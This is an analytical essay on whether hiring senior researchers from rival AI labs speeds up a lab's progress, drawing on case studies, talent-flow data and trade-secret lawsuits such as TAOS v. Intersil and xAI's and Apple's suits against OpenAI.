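Some earlier hires were made long enough ago to assess. OpenAI's list of contributors to ChatGPT, released in November 2022, includes Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Liam Fedus, who had all left Google that year. When people asked in early 2023 how a small company had beaten Google, hires like these seemed to be part of the answer.

The three recruits could have had only a limited role, because OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model it had finished training in early 2022, before they arrived. OpenAI had also already published the method it used to make the model helpful, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The recruits could have improved the last stages of training and prepared the product for release, and that may have mattered commercially. Google had shown its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the general public. In late 2022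 the companies differed largely in their willingness to release, and anyone comparing release dates would mistake that for a difference in capability.

Microsoft's deal with the startup Inflection comes closer to testing what happens when a whole team moves. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 employees, reportedly for about $650 million including a license. Two weeks earlier, Inflection had released a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training computation. The team thus brought recent experience, methods and working relationships, but Microsoft did not release a large language model of its own from this group until August 2025, when MAI-1-preview entered a popular chatbot ranking in 13th place.

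That result is weak evidence against the value of hiring, because new hires can speed up only the work their employer chooses to do, and Microsoft had less need for such a model than other companies did. It could already use OpenAI's models, and its contract with OpenAI restricted its own pursuit of the most advanced AI until the two companies renegotiated in October 2025.

### Recruits at Chinese labs

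Chinese companies have also hired researchers from leading labs, and the dates of these moves are often unclear. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's V2 model, announced in November 2025 that she was at Xiaomi. About five weeks later, Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, a strong open-weight model that it must have designed and mostly trained before the announcement. But Chinese media had reported almost a year earlier that Xiaomi was trying to hire Luo, so she may have been advising or working there for some time. Most of the model's layers attend only to nearby text, a well-known alternative to DeepSeek's compressed attention, which the model does not use.

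Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent is also hard to date. The press reported the move in September 2025, and Tencent named Yao its chief AI scientist in December. Tencent released its HY 2.0 model earlier in December, so whether an event study counts the model as coming before or after the hire depends on which date the evaluator uses. On either date, Yao arrived too late to have shaped the model's initial training.

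Wu Yonghui left Google after 17 years and took charge of basic research at Seed, ByteDance's AI group, in early 2025. In April, Seed released Seed1.5-Thinking, a competitive reasoning model. Seed had already released a good model in January, before Wu's arrival became public. DeepSeek published its method for training reasoning models that same month, and ByteDance was spending heavily on chips. Wu's influence is more likely to appear in later models, mixed with the influence of everyone else ByteDance has hired since.

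Other Chinese labs have done well with few known recruits from American rivals. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot produced competitive models without competing for the same talent. In late October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1678 on a test of office work, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder at 1659 and Google's newest model at 1609 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). These labs do have some ties to American companies, as Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, did research at Google and Meta as a student. But they show that a lab can stay near the frontier without hiring senior staff from the leading labs.

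### Expensive teams and short stays

Thinking Machines Lab is the clearest case of a well-funded team with much experience inside a leading lab that released little at first. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced the startup in February 2025 with about 60 people, 20 of them from OpenAI. It raised about $2 billion that summer. By January 2026, according to Kahn and Goldman, it had released one product, Tinker, a service for adapting open models that other companies had trained. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $1 billion and released no model.

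Knowledge of OpenAI's methods, even with a lot of money, was evidently not enough to produce a competitive model within a year. But neither result shows that the founders' knowledge was useless. Kahn and Goldman suggest that young labs may struggle to get enough chips, and Sutskever had said that his company might release nothing until it achieved a fundamental breakthrough.

Thinking Machines also lost people quickly. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025, and Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI together in January 2026. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI was partly trying to disrupt the startup's fundraising. If so, even a very generous offer doesn't imply that the hiring lab expected the recruit to speed up its work.

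Some of these researchers soon moved again. Zoph left OpenAI in June. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz joined Meta in August, seven months after returning to OpenAI. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch was leaving in September, after waiting for the company to launch its latest Muse models. Axios noted that several of Meta's other prized recruits had quit even sooner, some for OpenAI.

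Within weeks, a recruit can describe their previous lab's working methods and failed experiments, which colleagues will still know after the recruit leaves, but the recruit's judgment helps the new lab only while they work there. If labs whose recruits quit after three months progressed as quickly as labs whose recruits stayed, the know-how recruits brought with them would probably account for most of the benefit of hiring them. The comparison would need to allow for the possibility that recruits who quit early were the ones whose projects were going badly.

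### Whether source labs slowed down

A lab keeps its know-how when a researcher leaves, so a slowdown there afterward would be evidence that the person mattered, apart from any secrets they knew. Google in 2026 is the best case to examine because it lost many senior people within a few months and Artificial Analysis tested its models frequently.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Google says its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, will come out in June |
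| June 17–19 | Shazeer and Jumper announce their departures |
| Late June | Reports say that Google has moved the release to July |
| August 5 | Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers leave to found a startup; Hassabis gives up daily control of DeepMind |
| August 11 | A report ranks Google eighth among AI labs |
| September 30 | Gemini 4 Argon ties with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place |
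| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon ranks third |

In August, the departures seemed to have done serious damage. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) described Gemini 3.5 Pro as months late and mentioned the string of exits alongside the delay. IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) passed on a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google might have shelved the model. In early September, Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) said that Google still had not released the flagship, although it kept releasing smaller models.

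Four weeks later, Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, 23 points above Google's previous flagship (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Carbon then reached first place with 59. An evaluator measuring the effect of the departures in August would have found a large slowdown, but by October would have found none.

Both conclusions would be premature. The exits probably didn't delay Gemini 3.5 Pro, because some users could already try it in June. *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (IT之家, 2026) cites a source who said that Google wanted more feedback from early testers. Slow progress may instead have contributed to the exits. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), current and former staff said that people were leaving partly because they were frustrated with Google's place in the AI race.

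The recovery is equally ambiguous. Hassabis already praised Gemini 4 in his note to staff on August 5, seven weeks after Shazeer's announcement, but Shazeer and the others had probably helped plan that model. As with the coauthors of scientists who died, the loss may show only later, perhaps in the models Google releases in 2027.

OpenAI lost the founders of Anthropic by early 2021, Sutskever, Murati, Zoph and John Schulman in 2024, and a group of researchers to Meta in 2025. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as one of the two models ahead of Google's newest. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss also shows no obvious slowdown after the 2024 and 2025 departures, although it leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI might have progressed faster had everyone stayed, but if losing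 senior researchers regularly set a lab back by a year, it could hardly have remained a leader through three waves of departures.

Scores on the Artificial Analysis index are also not directly comparable across these months. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked above Muse Spark, which scored 52, but by the end of September Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 30. The model had not become worse, so the testers must have made the index harder. The one-point gap between Muse Spark's 52 in April and Argon's 53 in September therefore understates how far the frontier moved.

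### Data on talent flows

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) tracks more than 650 million professionals, so its data don't depend on a few famous names. According to Nolan, SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

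Zeki's later analysis covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. According to Nolan, Zeki found that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one it lost, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

These ratios partly reflect growth. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's technical staff has grown by 152% a year. At that rate, at most 40% of the staff (1/2.52) have been there for more than a year, and people who have just started a job rarely quit. Anthropic would therefore have a high ratio even if its established employees were no more likely to stay than those at other companies.

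A source lab can also lose famous specialists while gaining specialists overall. Zeki reports that specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined, and calls this a net loss. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 departures it would have lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31. Their number rose, though their share of the staff may have fallen. The data don't show whether the newcomers were as good as the people they replaced.

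The flows also don't track progress closely. DeepMind had the lowest of these hiring ratios in the quarter before its model took first place. Even a closer match would have been weak evidence that hires speed up a lab, because the comparison covers only four labs and researchers are drawn to labs that are already doing well.

Counts of individual moves are even less reliable. Keenable, an automated research tool, produced two lists from public reports. *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* (2026) counts 68 moves between labs from January 2025 to August 20, 2026, with 29 people joining Meta. *The AI talent war* (2026) covers almost the same period and counts 46 moves, with 19 people joining Meta. The counts differ partly because the lists include different labs, but neither list is complete. Names with the same English spelling also cause mistakes. In the autumn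 when reports linked Yao Shunyu of OpenAI with Tencent, another researcher with that name left Anthropic for DeepMind.

Public reports also overrepresent some employers. The longer Keenable list includes 13 people who moved from DeepMind to Meta and seven who moved to Anthropic. In Zeki's broader data for the most recent 12 months, more people left DeepMind for Anthropic than for Meta. The two sources cover different periods, but the discrepancy is most likely because journalists covered Meta's very large pay offers more closely than Anthropic's ordinary hiring.

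### Which cases become famous

Press coverage also depends on what happens after a hire. Labs have a reason to celebrate their recruits when they succeed, but they rarely publicize which recruits disappointed when they fail. This can make hires look effective even if, for example, 90 of them have no effect and journalists later write about the 30 whose new labs did best compared with the labs' earlier trends. If labs' results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.8 months, the figure estimated earlier from Epoch AI's scores, those 30 labs will be about two months ahead of their trends on average. That lead is almost as large as Buck's estimate of the value of inside information, but in this example it comes entirely from which hires the journalists chose to cover.

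The people who comment on a hire usually have an interest in how others see it. The hiring lab wants to justify the cost, and a reputation for success helps recruits negotiate their next job. The lab that lost the researcher wants to reassure its investors and remaining staff, as Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did in August when he told employees that the company still had the talent to compete. A lawsuit can also make a move famous, as with the xAI staff who joined OpenAI.

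Reporters also recognize researchers who have written celebrated papers or led large projects, and these researchers are likely to bring unusual skill and attract other recruits. A little-known engineer with more valuable secrets can change labs unnoticed. Estimates based on well-known hires may therefore be too high for a typical hire, and may reveal little about how much know-how moves between labs.

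| Move | What followed | Strongest other explanation | What the case supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google researchers to OpenAI, 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | OpenAI had already trained the underlying model | Help with the final stages at most |
| Inflection's team to Microsoft, March 2024 | MAI-1-preview, 17 months later | For the weak result: Microsoft could use OpenAI's models | No visible acceleration |
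| Shazeer to Google, August 2024 | A reasoning model after four months; Gemini 3 after 15 | Google's chips, merged labs and public methods | Possibly an effect of skill, but few rival secrets |
| Wu to ByteDance, early 2025 | Seed1.5-Thinking, about two months later | DeepSeek's published method | Too soon for a large effect on this model |
| OpenAI staff to Thinking Machines, by February 2025 | Tinker, October 2025 | For the weak result: limited computing power | Inside experience was not enough by itself |
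| OpenAI researchers and others to Meta, mid-2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Catching up after Llama 4 | Between zero and about a year, for the whole group |
| Yao to Tencent, September to December 2025 | HY 2.0, December 2025 | Tencent was already developing the model | Too soon for a large effect on this model |
| Luo to Xiaomi, announced November 2025 | MiMo-V2-Flash, five weeks later | Xiaomi was already training the model | Unclear, because the start date is uncertain |
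| Karpathy to Anthropic, May 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, by November | Work that began before the move | Too early to judge |
| Shazeer to OpenAI, June 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, by November | Work that began before the move | Too early to judge |
| Jumper to Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, by November | Work that began before the move | Too early to judge, and a general index may miss the effect |

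## Court records and the legal measure of a head start

Most public information about a hire is shared voluntarily, but a lawsuit can force companies to hand over private records. Courts also sometimes decide how many months one company gained by using another's information. Under US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Misappropriation means improperly acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret. A company that does this can gain a head start, which is the time it saves compared with developing the same thing lawfully. To take that advantage away, a court has to estimate T₀, the date the company would have reached the same point without the secret.

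### How a court arrived at 26 months

The clearest recent example concerns sensors that adjust a screen's brightness to the surrounding light. In June 2004, Texas Advanced Optoelectronic Solutions (TAOS) was discussing a merger with another chipmaker, Intersil, and told Intersil in confidence how it built these sensors. The talks ended in August, and Intersil quickly began using the information to develop its own sensors. TAOS sued in 2008. In 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld most of what Intersil had to pay, in *ams-OSRAM USA Inc. v. Renesas Electronics America, Inc.*, which uses the companies' present names. Intersil learned the secret in merger talks, but a court could measure the head start in the same way if a recruit had brought it.

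The courts first had to decide when Intersil could have learned the secret lawfully. The secret was a layout that alternated shielded and unshielded light detectors in equal numbers. TAOS released a sensor with this layout in early 2005, and a company may lawfully take a competitor's product apart to see how it works. Intersil did this in January 2006, and the trial judge used that date. The Federal Circuit moved the date to February 28, 2005, holding that it depended on when Intersil could have learned the secret, not when it actually did. TAOS's own expert agreed that the work would have taken only six days.

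The second step was to estimate how long Intersil would then have needed to produce a competitive sensor. The trial judge chose 26 months, partly because Intersil had taken that long after misappropriating the secret. Intersil also had little experience with such sensors and was far behind its competitors. The judge also found that Intersil had offered no evidence of how long it would have taken. On appeal, Intersil argued for seven months at most, although it had proposed 22 in an earlier appeal. The Federal Circuit upheld the 26 months, but it reviewed the figure only for clear error.

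The calculation is then simple:

end of head start = first lawful access + time needed to compete

The head start ended on April 28, 2007, 26 months after February 28, 2005. Apple had approved Intersil's sensor for the iPod Touch before then, in September 2006, so Intersil had to give up its profit of about $8.5 million on all the sensors it sold for that product, including those sold after April 2007. It kept its profits from the iPhone 3G because it did not begin the relevant sales work until August 2007.

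The 26 months determine which sales count as tainted. The acceleration is the gap between September 2006, when Intersil had a sensor good enough for Apple, and the date it would have had one anyway. The Federal Circuit did not calculate this gap, but its dates imply seven or eight months. The table shows how this estimate changes with the other figures in the case.

| First lawful access | Time needed to compete | Head start ends | Time saved, counting from September 2006 |
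|---|---|---|---|
| January 30, 2006 (jury and trial judge) | 26 months | March 2008 | 18 to 19 months |
| February 28, 2005 (Federal Circuit) | 26 months | April 2007 | 7 to 8 months |
| February 28, 2005 | 22 months (Intersil's earlier figure) | December 2006 | 3 to 4 months |
| February 28, 2005 | 7 months (Intersil's later figure) | September 2005 | None |

After two jury trials about a single component, plausible estimates of Intersil's head start still ranged from zero to a year and a half. More than half of that range comes from a disagreement about law rather than engineering, over whether to use the date Intersil could have learned the secret or the date it actually did. Intersil's own estimate fell by two thirds between appeals. An estimate for an AI lab would probably be at least as uncertain, because its models combine many methods.

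The legal date also differs from T₀ in a way that can make an acceleration look too short, because a company might not study a rival's product on the first day it could. If Intersil would have waited until the summer of 2005, it saved several months more than the court's dates imply. The date Intersil actually finished studying the product doesn't show when it would have finished without the secret, because a company that already has a secret has little reason to hurry to learn it again.

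### Money saved and time saved

Courts can also estimate the research and development costs a company avoided. In Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services, employees of Tata, an Indian technology company, downloaded thousands of documents about Epic's hospital software while working for one of Epic's customers. Tata used some of them to compare Epic's product with its own. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld $140 million in compensation based on the development costs Tata avoided. Epic did not have to prove that Tata released a better product or released one sooner.

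In Syntel v. TriZetto, a dispute over software for health insurers, a jury awarded about $285 million on the same theory, but another appeals court vacated the award in 2023. TriZetto had lost only about $8.5 million in profits, its secrets had kept their value, and a court order already barred Syntel from using them. The court held that Syntel's savings were not a proper measure of compensation in those circumstances. The award was more than 30 times the lost profits because it measured what Syntel gained rather than what TriZetto lost. A researcher's move between AI labs could produce a similar difference, since the lab the researcher left still has its know-how.

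Converting either award into months requires knowing how fast the company would have spent the money. A startup that spends $10 million a month on research would take 14 months to spend $140 million, while a lab that spends $1 billion a month would take about four days. The conversion also depends on whether the company would have done the work in sequence or all at once. Suppose a recruit's knowledge spares a lab ten training runs that each take a month and cost $5 million. The lab saves $50 million either way, but it saves ten months if it would have done the runs one after another and only one month if it would have done them all at once.

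Experts often start with what the secret's owner spent, but a later developer can usually do the same work for less. If better public methods cut the computation needed sixfold a year, computing that cost the owner $120 million last year would cost a newcomer about $20 million now, at the same chip prices. An award based on the owner's full cost would greatly overstate the costs an AI company had avoided.

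A royalty comes closer to measuring the value of a head start. For products that the award of profits did not cover, the jury in the TAOS case estimated what Intersil would have paid for a license. It heard testimony that Intersil would have agreed to pay royalties for ten years in return for benefits including "entering the market sooner". But the jury did not have to determine how much sooner, or what each month was worth.

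### Applying the two steps to AI

For an AI method, the date of first lawful access depends on what outsiders can learn from the finished model. Rivals can inspect an open-weight model's architecture on the day it comes out, much as Intersil could have taken apart a sensor. They may not be able to learn how a developer trained a closed model until someone publishes the method or another lab works it out. The first reasoning model to follow OpenAI's o1 came out only ten weeks later, although OpenAI had not published its training method, which gives a rough idea of how long that can take.

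Two Texas cases that the Federal Circuit cites show how much a head start can vary. In one, a court permanently barred a company from using a secret because there was no evidence that the company could have developed it without extensive and costly research. In the other, the court limited its order because any reasonably experienced craftsman who saw the product could have copied it. The layout of an open-weight model is like the product in the second case. The settings that keep a very large training run from failing are probably closer to the secret in the first.

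The time needed to compete depends on the company as well as the secret. The trial judge gave weight to Intersil's inexperience, and a leading AI lab would usually need less time than a new startup to develop the same method. So the same secret could give the startup a year's head start and the lab a few weeks'. The judge also used Intersil's actual development time, an approach that would work well for AI labs because the hiring lab's records could show how long it took to turn a recruit's idea into a working model. One could then assume that the lab would have needed about as long after learning the idea lawfully.

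A court would find it harder to decide how much of an AI model's success came from the secret. The judge attributed all of Intersil's iPod Touch profits to the misappropriation, because without it Intersil would have had no sensor to show Apple in September 2006. A language model combines many methods, and its developer could have released some version without almost any one of them. Removing a recruit's method might make the model 3% worse or delay it by two months. A court that treated the method as necessary for the whole model would overstate its effect.

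### xAI's lawsuits

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has filed the two best-known cases about researchers moving between AI labs. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models since February 2024. It alleged that Li had copied confidential files to a personal account that July, three days before resigning to join OpenAI. Li has denied wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

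xAI's *Complaint* (2025) claimed that the secrets could save competitors "billions in R&D dollars and years of engineering effort", but gave no calculation. Years of engineering effort can take much less calendar time when engineers work in parallel. Li joined a team of about 20 engineers, and a team of that size does one engineer's year of work in less than three weeks. The claim also describes potential savings rather than anything a rival had done with the secrets.

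A judge temporarily barred Li from working for OpenAI until xAI confirmed that Li no longer had its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, points out that this protected xAI but weakened its later case against OpenAI. Because Li never started work, xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used Li's knowledge on the job, and no one can measure how the hire would have affected OpenAI's progress.

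xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025, after eight employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time. It said that OpenAI had encouraged them to bring source code and other secrets. In OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), the company replied that having had access to secrets is not the same as misusing them, and that xAI never alleged that anyone had actually given it the files. xAI then amended its complaint to allege, among other things, that OpenAI had used the secrets to accelerate the development of its language models. This was a direct claim of acceleration, but xAI would have needed facts to support it.

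Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on February 24, 2026, but allowed xAI to try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), Lin wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI"; xAI had pointed instead to the eight departures. She found no plausible allegation that OpenAI had acquired or used any of xAI's secrets. The departures, like records of researchers' career moves, showed only that someone had an opportunity to take a method to a new employer.

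xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused, saying that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). In March xAI filed a narrower complaint about a presentation that Li had allegedly given while OpenAI was recruiting him. It said that Li had revealed how xAI used reinforcement learning and other post-training methods for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, and that OpenAI was behind in these areas. OpenAI had earlier denied that the presentation took place. It had also released the first reasoning model ten months before Grok 4, so xAI would have had to explain which parts of its training OpenAI still lacked.

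Lin dismissed this version on June 15, 2026, and did not allow another. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she considered questions about a candidate's past work a routine part of hiring. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* gives two reasons for the ruling. xAI had not shown that OpenAI knew or should have known that Li was disclosing secrets, and even if Li had disclosed some, OpenAI had only received them passively, which does not legally count as acquiring them.

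The dismissal does not settle whether OpenAI gained anything. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. Lin therefore did not have to decide whether Li's presentation contained anything useful, whether OpenAI's engineers applied it or whether any model came out sooner. Under her reasoning, a lab could in principle learn a valuable method from a candidate who talked freely, save three months and still not be liable.

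The case also shows why such lawsuits may produce little evidence. Plaintiffs usually get a rival's internal records through discovery, when each side must disclose relevant documents. Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin was inclined to delay discovery until she had considered OpenAI's request to dismiss the case. A company therefore needs some evidence of use before it can see the records most likely to contain it. Suing without that evidence can also be expensive. OpenAI has asked the court to make xAI pay about $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees.

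### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on July 10, 2026, over consumer devices, not language models. *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) alleges that a former Apple engineer downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief, who had spent 24 years at Apple, asked job candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews, and that OpenAI had one of Apple's suppliers carry out a secret metal-finishing technique. OpenAI denies the allegations and says in *Apple is getting this wrong* that it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets.

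These claims fill some of the gaps in xAI's case. xAI said that OpenAI had listened to a candidate, while Apple says that OpenAI asked for specific confidential material and then used some of it. A metal finish is easier to examine than a training method, because an expert can compare two pieces of metal. Daily Journal's *Apple seeks injunction in trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Apple argued in August that OpenAI had taken the secrets to accelerate its hardware plans, but Apple has not publicly said by how many months.

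Apple has already obtained more of OpenAI's records than xAI did. On October 13, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to hand over copies of data from devices they had already examined, along with guides that interviewers used with Apple candidates. He also allowed Apple to question three people under oath. But he refused, for now, to order early disclosure of all OpenAI's research and development documents on metal finishes, power management and batteries, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). The records he ordered could show what former employees took, but the research and development documents would be more useful for estimating how much time OpenAI saved.

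The next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI's request to dismiss the whole case was still pending. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to copy data from 14 employees' devices for examination. On October 28, AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported a further order for details of employees' devices and OpenAI's recruitment practices. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI used any of Apple's secrets.

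The agreement could eventually provide some indirect evidence. If OpenAI stops using the disputed information and its device still comes out on schedule, the information was probably not saving it much time by then. It could still have saved time earlier, and engineers can't forget what they have learned.

Know-how may also have moved from OpenAI to Apple. In October OpenAI alleged that an employee who had come from Apple and later returned there had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. Apple said it had found no evidence of this. If both companies' allegations are true, comparing their release dates would understate what each gained.

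### Proving that a method shaped a closed model

Beck Reed Riden's commentary argues that the use of a trade secret is unusually hard to prove in AI because even the people who build language models don't fully understand them. It cites statements to that effect by Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This is a serious obstacle if the secret is a set of training data and the question is how it changed a model's behavior. It matters less if the secret is a training method, because the engineers who trained the model know which method they used and their code records it, even if nobody can explain the resulting network. The main obstacle to proving use of a method is that outsiders can't see those records.

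Courts sometimes treat a competitor's fast progress as evidence that it used stolen technology. In WeRide v. Kun Huang, a self-driving car company accused Huang, its former head of hardware technology, of taking its source code to a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after Huang's last day at WeRide, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities. Beck Reed Riden reports that WeRide's expert thought AllRide could not have developed these abilities independently in that time, and that in 2019 the court accepted this as one reason to order AllRide to stop using the code. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where the code would have been useful.

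The inference is valid only if the expert is right about how long honest development takes, which would be easy to get wrong in AI. DeepSeek also needed only ten weeks to follow o1, without any widely reported hire from OpenAI, because it already had a suitable method. If it had hired an OpenAI researcher that September, an expert could have made much the same argument against it. An AI company making this argument would need to show that the hiring lab had not already begun the work.

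Other courts have accepted shared mistakes as evidence. In a case between two makers of design software, the defendant's products had the same odd bugs as the plaintiff's, which were hard to explain without copying. Shared bugs reveal copied code, but a researcher who remembers a method and writes a new program for it usually won't reproduce them.

Internal records could answer many questions that outsiders can't. Experiment logs would show when the hiring lab first tested a method and how many alternatives had failed by then. If the lab had been getting steadily closer before the recruit arrived, it probably would have succeeded soon anyway. Messages could show who suggested the method and whether that person mentioned the source lab. They might also contain the only evidence that a recruit shared knowledge of failures, for example by telling colleagues not to bother with an idea because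 it had not worked elsewhere.

Design documents and schedules from before the hire would be particularly valuable because they contain the lab's own estimate of T₀, made when nobody was thinking about a lawsuit. Suppose a lab planned in January to reach a certain score by October, hired a researcher in February and reached the score in July. The plan suggests an acceleration of three months. If the lab's previous projects had finished two months late on average, the better estimate is five months. An evaluator would also have to correct for anything else that may have changed in the meantime, such as the lab buying more computers or shifting its priorities.

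A court could also order a technical test, in which experts train small models with and without the disputed method to estimate its compute-equivalent gain. A method worth 1.5 times the computation, for example, would equal about 2.7 months of progress at sixfold growth a year. The logs would then help the court judge whether the lab would have found the method itself before that advantage mattered. The test might be wrong for a method that works best at large scale, and neither company would want the other's experts to run it.

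Even if a court obtained all this evidence, the public might see little of it. Judges usually let companies keep their technical secrets out of the public record, and many cases end before a verdict. Waymo, Google's sister company, sued Uber in 2017 over an engineer who had allegedly taken about 14,000 files on self-driving cars. The companies settled during the trial the next year for Uber shares worth about $245 million. They agreed on that figure to end the case, so it doesn't measure how much time Uber had saved.

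### Lawful transfers and selective lawsuits

Trade-secret law covers only part of what a researcher brings to a new employer. Researchers may lawfully use their skill, judgment and ability to attract colleagues anywhere. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not let courts assume that former employees will inevitably use their old employer's secrets in a similar job. In 2020, a California court ruled for Apple, the defendant, holding that hiring someone who still knows things about a competitor is not misappropriation without some further wrongful act. A legal measure of a head start would therefore exclude much of the acceleration such a hire produces, even if a court could measure the rest perfectly.

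A specific secret can still be protected when a researcher carries it only in memory. Some knowledge of failures can be protected too, since the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most states have adopted, says that research proving a process won't work can be a trade secret. Such knowledge may be among the most useful know-how a researcher brings to a new employer, but its use is among the hardest to prove in court, because using it means not running certain experiments, and labs don't log experiments they never considered.

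Companies also sue selectively. xAI and Apple both based their accusations largely on files and devices, because copying leaves evidence that an employer can find. A researcher who takes no files but remembers why three large training runs failed leaves the source lab with much less evidence. The lab also may not want to sue, because it would have to identify its secrets to the court and might discourage people from joining it. Court cases will therefore overrepresent employees accused of taking documents, and a head start in months estimated from one of these cases could be far too high or too low for an ordinary hire.
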